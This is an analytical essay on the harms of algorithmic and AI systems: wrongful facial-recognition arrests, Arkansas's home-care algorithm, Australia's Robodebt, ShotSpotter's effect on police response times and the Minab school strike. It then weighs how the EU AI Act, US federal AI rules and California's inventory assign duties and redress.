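In Angela Lipps's case, the software may not have made a mistake. In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. In July, US marshals arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. She had lost her home and car by the time prosecutors dropped the charges on Christmas Eve,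 after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee.

The police have admitted part of what went wrong. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), Dave Zibolski, then Fargo's police chief, explained that police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched using the photograph on the fake card, not the bank's footage of the woman. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had used both. A week earlier, his department had said it used the right safeguards. Zibolski apologised for the damage to public trust but did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open.

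West Fargo police had the same match but did not charge her. They told MPR News they lacked enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

The published accounts don't establish whose photograph was on the card. If the fraudster had used Lipps's, the match was correct, but it was not evidence of who had carried the card into the bank. If the photograph showed somebody else, the match was also false. Either way, the detectives showed interpretation bias by treating a match to the photograph as an identification of the person who carried the card.

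Lipps sued the city and a detective, Lucas Heck, for $10 million in September 2026. Her complaint, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), alleges that she did not look like the woman in the footage, that Heck did not investigate properly before asking for a warrant and that the force had not trained its officers to use face matches. It doesn't accuse Heck of running the search himself. The city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026).

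According to her own complaint, Tennessee held her in jail while it resolved alleged probation violations from an earlier, unrelated case. Under the chain-of-harm test, the match clearly contributed to her arrest and her weeks in North Dakota, but how much it contributed to her 108 days in Tennessee is less certain.

### The Kentucky ruling

In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss a similar lawsuit. Police had jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he was not at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He is suing Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

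According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. For now, the judge denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right.

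At this stage a judge asks only whether the plaintiff would have a case if the allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Kilmer did anything wrong. He denies the allegations and may still show that he had other evidence. But the ruling makes it harder for an officer to argue that nobody could have known a match alone was not enough.

### Immigration officers' phones

In 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that arrests and deports people, began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at a person's face, and the app searches government photographs and returns a name and immigration details. The technology news site 404 Media, which revealed the app that June, reported that it could search about 200 million images.

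Border officers had already used face matching at airports, but under much easier conditions. A traveller stands still for a camera, and the software usually compares the photo with a small gallery built from the flight's passenger list. If it finds no match, an officer can check the passport. On the street, people move, the light varies, the gallery can be far larger, and the person may have no documents to show. At one false match per million comparisons, a search of 200 million images would yield about 200 false candidates, so a street app needs a much stricter threshold than an airport gate.

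The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, has said the app uses a deliberately high threshold and searches only limited immigration records. A high threshold would reduce false matches, but an officer who treats every match as certain would still be misled by those that remain. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic member of Congress, said in 2025 that ICE officials had told his committee's staff that a match was a "definitive" finding of a person's status, and that an officer could follow it even when shown a birth certificate. In January 2026, 404 Media reported testimony that the app had returned two different, incorrect names for the same woman in Oregon.

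One woman's case can't establish an error rate. To measure one, ICE would have to test the app on street photos of people whose identities the agency had confirmed in another way. The change of purpose would still matter, because a false match at an airport may delay a traveller by a few minutes, while one on the street can lead to detention.

### Rules that a match is only a lead

Police forces usually respond to wrongful arrests with a rule that a match is an investigative lead and not an identification. Jacksonville Beach had such a rule before Dillon's arrest, in an April 2022 order that called results "strictly investigative leads". According to Osorio's complaint, the Florence police had a similar policy. Neither rule prevented the arrest, and the wording may be part of the reason. An officer who shows a witness some photographs after a match can honestly believe he has followed up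 the lead. According to the ACLU, the Jacksonville Beach order did not specify what other evidence an officer needed.

Fargo adopted a more detailed policy in March 2026, the day after Zibolski's apology. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) requires a supervisor's approval before a search and a second review before the case goes to a prosecutor. Officers must record how many leads the search produced and what else they did to identify the person. They should submit every picture from an incident, which in Lipps's case would have included the bank's footage. They may no longer use other police forces' searches.

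But the policy doesn't mention line-ups, so an officer might still count one as independent evidence. Detroit's rule is clearer on this point, and Indiana has a similar one. At least twenty American jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police from using face matching.

### What would have prevented each arrest

Nobody can rerun these investigations, but the published facts suggest which single change would most likely have stopped each arrest.

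| Arrest | Change most likely to have prevented it | Would a better algorithm have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Refusing to count a line-up built from the match as evidence | Possibly, by leaving him off the list |
| Dillon | Telling the judge that the suspect was a regular customer and Dillon lived 300 miles away | Possibly, though the picture was very poor |
| Lipps | Checking where she was on the days of the thefts | Not if the card carried her photograph |
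| Osorio | Telling the judge how the detective had identified him | Unclear from the published facts |

One rule would probably have covered all four arrests: a warrant requires evidence that would still point to the suspect if the match were wrong. Bank records, phone locations and a plate-camera sighting can meet that standard, but a witness picking the suspect from photographs selected around the match can't. The rule applies whichever source of harm caused the false match, so a detective can use it without knowing about templates or training data.

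There was time for extra checks in Dillon's case. O'Connell received his name in December 2023, and the arrest came eight months later. For more than six of those months, the case file contains no entries. In some other cases, the delay will carry a risk that a dangerous suspect reoffends.

Even a brief arrest can do lasting harm. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes a man whom the Jacksonville sheriff's office wrongly arrested. He lost $45,000, a court separated him from his daughter for a time, and a police report remained even though a judge had ordered the case expunged.

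### Crimes solved and suspects cleared

Supporters of face matching point out that it also catches criminals. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. It credited the cameras with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025 and counted ten false alerts among more than three million faces. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, though ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups with confidence.

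These impressive figures come from a use that avoids several of the problems in the American cases. The watchlist is far smaller than a state's collection of driver's licence photographs, and an officer can compare the person with the picture and ask for identification before making an arrest. The number of arrests also doesn't show how many of those people police would have found anyway.

Face matching can also clear people. In a Florida case that *The New York Times* reported in 2022, prosecutors had charged Andrew Conlyn with killing a friend by reckless driving. Conlyn said that he had been the passenger and that a stranger had pulled him from the car. His lawyers used face-matching software to identify the stranger from police video, the man confirmed Conlyn's account, and prosecutors dropped the charge. The lawyers used the match properly, as a lead to a witness whose memory did not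 depend on the software.

That is a good argument against banning such searches altogether, but it doesn't justify arrests on a match alone. Those arrests can also leave the crime unsolved. The man in the McDonald's had apparently ordered by phone or online, and the ACLU alleges police never asked the restaurant for the order records, which could have included his phone number or payment details.

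## Harms that the three sources do not explain

Training data, use in unintended settings and misread outputs account for much of what went wrong in the facial recognition arrests, but they don't explain some other harms well. All three are kinds of systematic error, either in a system's outputs or in how people interpret them. They don't cover a programmer's one-off mistake or a system that causes harm even though its outputs are correct. One way to test whether a source explains a harm is to imagine fixing only that source and ask whether the harm would still have happened.

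### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people at home with tasks such as bathing and cooking. In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person needed. In 2016 the state replaced the nurses' decisions with an algorithm that calculated the hours from a health questionnaire. The algorithm set the hours of about 8,000 people, according to the Associated Press (2018), and many of them lost much of their care although their health had not changed.

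The algorithm got the hours wrong for more than 19 percent of beneficiaries. Hoffmann recounts that, despite repeated complaints, neither the agency nor its vendor found the errors until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software.

Officials trusted the algorithm too much, which explains why its errors lasted but not where they came from. They kept applying its results to people whose needs were plainly the same as the year before. This is the best case for one of the three sources, but nobody misread the output, which was a number of hours. Nurses also had little freedom to overrule it. In 2018 a federal official told Arkansas that it could not let nurses use their discretion to allocate hours, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

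Coding mistakes therefore need their own category, which probably also includes the miscalculated inputs in Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. The remedy is to work out some cases by hand. If 19 percent of results are wrong, a random sample of 20 files has a better than 98 percent chance of including at least one error. The person checking must know which rules the software was supposed to follow in order to recognize it.

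Correcting the code would not have ended the harm, though. The AI Incident Database records that small changes in the answers could change the hours drastically, which may have been a flaw in the rules themselves. A state judge, Wendell Griffen, stopped the formula in May 2018 because the state had not given the public adequate notice of it. The simpler system that followed classified 30 percent of people in the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who fought the cuts. Many lost their care before they could appeal. A later lawsuit over cuts in the programme ended in a settlement, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023) reports.

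Coding errors and over-reliance can also combine. Mikey Dickerson, a former head of the U.S. Digital Service, gives an older example in Military Times, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, introduced in 1982. Flaws in its software led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. The machine also halted so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Better software would have prevented the overdoses, and clearer messages might have prevented some of them by giving operators a reason to stop.

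### Robodebt

Robodebt was the Australian government's scheme to recover welfare overpayments between 2015 and 2019. It used simple automation, not machine learning, so it would fall outside the AI Act's definition of AI. It is still a useful test because an agency could build a learned model into an equally unlawful policy.

Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office held only yearly figures. Information Age reports that the Department of Human Services averaged the yearly total and used the result to look for overpayments.

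Suppose a waiter earns A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. In the other 13 fortnights he has no work and claims benefit. To keep the sums simple, assume the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights without work | 13 fortnights at work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | A$500 | A$0 |
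| Pay according to averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | A$50 | A$50 |

The waiter correctly received A$500 in each fortnight he did not work. Averaging makes it look as if he was entitled to only A$50, so the formula produces a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although he owes nothing. The formula would be correct for a colleague who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. An expert who reported to the public inquiry into the scheme writes in The Conversation that averaging was especially unreliable for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

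The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the department's use of averaging was both inaccurate and unlawful. In its July 2023 report, the commission called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It referred several people for civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

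Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. It collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The New Daily (2023) puts the 2020 settlement at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to court approval, which would bring compensation to A$587 million. According to SBS, Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, had thought a compensation scheme would be too complex to set up and preferred higher welfare payments.

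Robodebt can be described as transfer context bias, but that makes the department's decision to demand money sound like an accident when it was a policy. The tax office collects yearly totals to tax yearly income, and the department used them to decide what somebody had earned in a particular fortnight. This mismatch explains how the false debts arose, and recognising it identifies a repair, since the waiter's debt disappears as soon as someone looks at his payslips. But the department designed the scheme for this purpose, so it never left its intended use. Schneider's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* also reports that people in government had known from the start that the scheme conflicted with social security law.

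### ShotSpotter and integration harm

Hoffmann gives scheduling software used by Starbucks as an example of integration harm, in which a working system does not suit its setting. The software matched staff shifts to predicted customer numbers to save the company money. Workers often received their schedules at short notice, and their weekly hours, and therefore their pay, varied dramatically.

Hoffmann's example from policing is ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system sold by SoundThinking. Microphones on buildings and lamp posts pick up loud noises, a model classifies each as gunfire or something else, and a reviewer at the company checks the recording before the police send officers. The system can detect shootings that nobody reports, but officers have to attend each one.

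*The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology* (Topper and Ferrazares, 2024) measured how this affected police response times to other emergency calls in Chicago. The city introduced ShotSpotter in 12 of its 22 police districts, in stages, between January 2017 and May 2018. The researchers compared the change in response times after each district's sensors went live with the change over the same period in districts without them. This design, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that slowed police equally across the city. The data covered the most urgent 911 calls from the public between 2016 and 2022, but not the ShotSpotter alerts themselves.

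On average, it took about a minute longer to send an officer and about two minutes longer for one to arrive. The delays were worse when a district was short of officers:

| | Increase in time until police sent an officer | Increase in time until an officer arrived |
|---|---|---|
| All days | 23% | 13% |
| Days with more officers than the median | 14% | 8% |
| Days with fewer officers than the median | 27% | 17% |

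The chance that one of these calls led to an arrest fell by 9 percent, from a low base of about 3 in 100. In the journal version of the paper, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) give almost the same figures (22, 13 and 9 percent) for calls unrelated to gunfire.

The researchers attribute the slower arrivals to workload. ShotSpotter sent police out about 70 times a day, and each visit occupied roughly three officers for 20 minutes, or about 75 hours of police time a day in total. On the day shift, which had the fewest alerts, officers arrived hardly any later than before.

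But workload may not explain the whole delay. Each extra alert in a district was associated with a delay of about six seconds in sending an officer. At the average of six alerts a day, that accounts for 36 seconds of the extra minute. Either the delays don't rise linearly with the number of alerts, or something else about the rollout contributed. Police opened new support centres with crime-prediction software at around the same time, but the result held when Topper and Ferrazares allowed for them. The arrival times are less certain than the dispatch times because officers failed to record about 45 percent of arrivals.

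SoundThinking has published a detailed reply to a different analysis, the UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter*. That analysis reports that after the city switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, urgent calls unrelated to gunfire got a response 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had lost their sensors. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that this compares summer with winter, and that areas without sensors also improved by about two minutes. Both are good objections, and Robert Vargas, who led the analysis, wrote to a city council committee that he had not meant it to "establish definitive causation", according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026). But neither objection applies to Topper and Ferrazares, who controlled for the date of every call and for citywide changes.

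The company also argues that ShotSpotter gets police to shootings faster, which could be true even if other callers wait longer. In Chicago police data, the gain was about 2.4 minutes. South Side Weekly reports that a study using patrol car locations found a gain of only about ten seconds. A stronger argument for the system is the University of Chicago Crime Lab's estimate that it saved about 85 gunshot victims a year, mainly by bringing help sooner. The Crime Lab put the chance that it does so at roughly three in four.

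Topper and Ferrazares found no lasting change in the number of gun victims, but that count would not show whether more victims survived. They also found that police took 69 seconds longer to reach medical emergencies, where ambulance crews sometimes have to wait for police to make the scene safe. They did not measure how many patients died as a result, so nobody knows whether ShotSpotter prevented more deaths than it caused.

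The delays are better labelled integration harm than transfer context bias. They could count as transfer context bias if a gunshot detector's conditions of use include enough officers to answer its alerts, since a short-staffed police force would then fall outside them. But the delays can occur even when the output is entirely correct. With a perfect detector, police would answer alerts only for real shootings, and a woman who phoned about a burglar would still have to wait, though nothing about her appears in the system's data. Fewer false alarms would free some officers, but Joh (2022), in *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing*, makes the broader point that the technology changed how Chicago's police behaved, so technical improvements alone are not enough.

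ShotSpotter can also cause harm when police misread its output. An alert is evidence of a noise at a certain place, but an officer may treat it as evidence against a person standing nearby. In August 2025 Chicago settled a lawsuit by agreeing that an alert alone does not justify a stop or a pat-down, according to *Operational Agency* (2026).

For integration harm, Hoffmann recommends an impact assessment before an agency adopts a system. In Chicago, a useful assessment could have started by multiplying the expected number of alerts a day by the officers per alert and the minutes per visit, to estimate the officer time needed each day. The police could then have asked which calls those officers would otherwise have answered.

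### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 175. At least 123 of the dead were children, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

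The Pentagon had not published the findings of its formal investigation by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). It opened the investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the results in July, and in October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would withhold them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

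Their accounts agree that the target information was years out of date. The school building had once been part of a military base, but a fence had separated the two since at least 2016. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled the building a military target when they reached Central Command, which ran the war. An analyst had noted the changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main database, so the people choosing targets never saw the note. Three sources also told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says these warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

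The accounts differ over the role of software. Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a program that reduces hours or days of strike planning to minutes. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, sources blame people for failing to update the target information, which gave reviewers little reason to doubt it. Pentagon investigators also listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, according to press reports in September. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

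The old database entry was a record that people and software consulted when they chose the target, not data that a model learned from, so retraining a model would not have corrected it. The dogs' prescriptions behind one woman's NarxCare score were also consulted records rather than training data. Wrong or stale inputs are a separate source of harm from biased training data, and the remedy is to correct the record and connect the systems that hold the corrections.

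Interpretation bias fits better. If staff believed that Maven checked the age of its information, they may have taken the absence of a warning to mean that the target was current. A nurse who treats the lack of a sepsis alert as an all-clear makes the same mistake. However, CNN's sources say that there were warnings and officials bypassed them, which would not be a misunderstanding of the software. Both accounts could be true of different people in the same command.

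Palantir's statement concerns responsibility and doesn't show what Maven could have detected or what the company had told its users to expect. Whether the strike passes the chain-of-harm test is also uncertain, at least until the Pentagon releases its report. The wrong entry was older than the software's use in this war and might have led to the same strike without it. But when planning takes minutes, people have less time to compare a new satellite picture with an old one. Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder, but the published reports don't establish whether the school was among them.

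### What a source label can settle

It seems better to keep the three sources narrow and to add coding errors, wrong inputs, bad policy and side effects as further headings. The three could be stretched to cover all four cases if stale target records counted as a data problem, a short-staffed police force as an unintended setting, and officials' faith in a broken formula as a misread output. The list would then be complete but much less useful, because fixing a "data problem" could mean retraining a model, updating a database or debugging code.

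Even the longer list may have gaps, because Hoffmann derived its six mechanisms from incidents in a database. Hoffmann points out that some harms, such as the effect of AI over-reliance on education, rarely occur as separate incidents.

The four cases also show how much harm can remain when the software does exactly what its designers wanted:

| Case | Harm that would have remained | More promising repair |
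|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Cuts that followed from the rules themselves | Hand-checked cases, public notice, and appeals before any cut |
| Robodebt | All of it | Proof of actual fortnightly pay before any demand for money |
| ShotSpotter | Slower responses to other calls | More officers, or a lower priority for some alerts |
| Minab | Probably the strike | Current records, and time to check them |

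A label is useful when it leads to the right entry in the last column, but it does not establish who is to blame. "Coding error" accurately describes part of what happened in Arkansas. Somebody at the developer presumably made the error, but the agency kept using the software while complaints came in. How much blame each deserves depends on what they knew and what they could have done.

Fixing a system doesn't show that it should exist. If Chicago hired enough officers to answer every alert and every call, its residents could still disagree about whether gunshot sensors were worth the money, or whether they wanted police on their streets that often. Even if Arkansas had corrected every error in its code, it would still have had to decide whether a formula should replace a nurse's judgement.

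## Legal duties and redress for each source of harm

The law has to specify who must prevent each fault and who must remedy it afterwards, even though identifying a fault's source doesn't settle who is to blame. The European Union's AI Act divides these duties between developers and deployers, roughly according to the three sources of harm. The US federal government puts nearly all of them on the agency that uses the system. Most of the European duties do not apply yet, and US agencies have considerable room to avoid theirs.

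### Duties in the AI Act

Most of the relevant duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, and many used in policing, migration, hiring and education. If Carol Dunmore's town were in the EU, its fraud tool would probably be high-risk. A system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task can be exempt, but not if it profiles people, as the town's tool does.

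| Fault | Developer's duty | Deployer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Training data bias | Check that the data suit the intended purpose and look for gaps and biases (Article 10) | Use suitable input data, where the deployer controls them (Article 26) |
| Transfer context bias | State the intended purpose and warn of foreseeable misuse (Article 13) | Follow the instructions and monitor the system (Article 26) |
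| Interpretation bias | Explain the output and design the system so that people can interpret it (Articles 13 and 14) | Choose competent, trained overseers (Article 26) |
| Over-reliance | Design the system so that overseers can stay aware of automation bias and override it (Article 14) | Give overseers authority and support (Article 26) |

Under Article 10, developers must examine where their data came from, what they assume the data measure, and whether biases could lead to discrimination. Carol's software firm would have had to consider that the label "fraud found" recorded what investigators found, not how much fraud took place. But the Act requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible", so a firm that looked carefully for bias and missed some may still have complied.

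Checking for bias often requires sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, which DWP mostly lacked when it checked its advances model. The EU AI Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect bias, under strict conditions. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the EU extended the legal basis for this use in July 2026.

Article 3 defines a tool's intended purpose by everything the developer supplies, including sales material. If the firm's brochure recommended the tool to housing offices everywhere, a line in the manual limiting it to large cities would not fully protect the firm. The article also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour the developer could expect. Developers must warn deployers of the risks such misuse creates. If the firm had consistently limited the tool to large cities and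 given this warning, the town would bear most of the fault for ignoring the instructions.

The firm's manual explained that the score was a rank, which might satisfy Article 13. Article 14 is more demanding, because it requires the developer to design the system so that its overseers can interpret the output correctly. A red "high risk" banner that most caseworkers misread would be hard to defend under that rule.

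Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm a face match separately before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities. This rule might not have protected Robert Dillon, because two officers comparing the same poor picture with the same stored photograph can easily make the same mistake.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies to assess, before they first use a high-risk system, whom it will affect, how it could harm them and how they can complain. This duty comes closest to covering integration harm. Systems that dispatch police are on the high-risk list, so a European city that bought ShotSpotter might have to consider the emergency callers who would wait longer while police responded to its alerts.

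### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a system's provider, the Act's term for the developer, if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. For example, a welfare office that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to judge whether applicants qualify for benefits takes on the developer's duties. These include duties on training data, even though the office did not choose the data and may never see it.

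The original developer must normally help by supplying information and technical access. However, Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* describes an exception for developers that expressly forbade anyone to change the system into a high-risk one. A developer could avoid this duty with one sentence in its terms of use. Makers of general-purpose models must separately give some documentation to those who build on them, but an agency would be unwise to build a benefits system on a product whose terms forbid it.

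Carol's town, by contrast, had a tool that was already high-risk and used it to score a different group of people without changing the software. The town would probably remain a deployer, with a duty to follow the instructions but no duty to find better training data.

### Which duties apply now

As of December 2026, only the definitions in Article 3 apply, as they have since February 2025. Articles 10, 13, 14, 25, 26 and 27 were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier. According to National Law Review, it moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as law enforcement and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

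The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not have been delayed. It lets people ask a deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision that seriously affected them. The amended timetable quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk but not Article 86, which therefore took effect on 2 August 2026. An agency could argue that, until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system to explain.

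Europeans also have older rights under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which restricts serious decisions made solely by automated means. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the rule might still cover a benefits score that a caseworker routinely approves.

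### The US federal memorandum

The main AI rules for American federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments", which turn general principles into procedures. They bind agencies but generally don't give an affected person a right to sue.

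Agencies must apply seven practices to every "high-impact" use of AI. Each is better at catching some faults than others:

| Required practice | Faults it is most likely to catch |
|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Transfer context bias and coding errors |
| Impact assessment, with a summary of the data and an independent review | Training data bias and integration harm |
| Monitoring, including for changes in the context of use | Transfer context bias |
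| Training for operators | Interpretation bias |
| Human oversight | Errors in single cases, if the oversight works |
| Human review and appeal for affected people | Wrong inputs and other errors in single cases |
| Feedback from users and the public | Integration harm |

An agency must test a vendor's system even if the vendor keeps the code secret. It must either query the system and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.

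A use is high-impact if the output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, among other things, people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that such uses in benefit fraud detection, face matching and hiring are high-impact. It exempts intelligence agencies and, under certain conditions, small pilots. Its definition of AI also excludes software that follows only human-written rules, so the memorandum might not cover an American system like Robodebt.

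Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to adopt the practices or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that following it would increase overall risks or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must renew the waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

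### What federal agencies have reported

Federal agencies listed about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact. According to GovExec (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 215 of these. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about safeguards. When that information is missing, outsiders can't tell whether an agency skipped a test or just didn't report it.

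Some agencies added missing compliance information around the deadline. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the VA completed the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment. The State Department's entries still had no information about appeals. The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security had not posted updates, although Homeland Security runs Mobile Fortify, the face-matching app that immigration officers use on the street.

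Other agencies reclassified some tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the seven practices. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools. That may be reasonable for an office assistant, but it is harder to assess for law enforcement tools. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. Nine belonged to the Justice Department, and the 32 included tools for sorting threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

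Agencies also decided that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that uses in their categories are high-impact, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told the site that it can be "really hard to tell" whether an output is the principal basis for a decision, and easier to tell whether it is part of the decision at all. Her test of whether the output is part of the decision seems better, because an official who believes she makes up her own mind may in practice follow nearly every flag, and the memorandum's wording lets her agency rely on that belief. However, many more harmless tools would then need the full set of safeguards.

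Later guidance may narrow the high-impact category further. In August 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

Homeland Security went further with a directive that took effect in September. The department's chief AI officer can now waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, as long as the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that a waiver needs no independent review, public notice or expiry date. OMB's conditions should still apply to the seven practices, but they don't cover the department's additional bans.

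Bowman also pointed out a risk of transfer context bias. The directive encourages the department's branches to share AI models, so one branch may use a model that another built and tested for a different mission. OMB treats a significant change of context or purpose as a reason to reassess a system, which would help if the borrowing branch recognises the change.

### California's inventory

Since 2023, California law has required an annual inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. The first inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), received responses from 198 of 204 agencies, and none reported using a high-risk system. The second, the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), lists six in use. Three help the prison service assess prisoners and parolees, two look for cheating by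 students, and one looks for fraud in unemployment claims.

The state had already been using AI for years. Johnson's *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* notes that the prison service had used COMPAS, one of the six, for at least a decade. The employment department's fraud detection had paused benefits for 600,000 people in the last week of 2020. The technology department said it found more systems the second time because it examined agencies' answers more thoroughly and met with them to ask questions.

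An agency's report that it uses no such systems is therefore weak evidence that it uses none. The count of six may also be too low, because each agency still decides whether its systems meet the legal definition, and the law exempts the courts and the University of California. The inventory also describes safeguards without showing how well they work. For instance, the employment department says it would analyse and correct any bias it detected, but gives no error rates.

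### Who should answer for the harm

The last person to handle a decision is often the easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that an operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the institution behind it. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

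One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the command to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed, but it had stuck open. Many people blamed the operators, although the panel did not show the valve's actual position.

The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash in Arizona had been looking at a phone and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had disabled the car's emergency braking during automated driving and cut the crew from two people to one. The driver had little control but could still have prevented the death by watching the road. Uber, however, had made it much more likely that one person's lapse would be fatal.

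There is a good argument for holding operators accountable when they ignore evidence in front of them. Software does not force a detective to leave a suspect's alibi out of a warrant application. He chooses to do it, and the risk of a personal lawsuit, which the Kentucky ruling preserved, may make others more careful. The argument is much weaker for a caseworker who has three minutes per file and a misleading screen.

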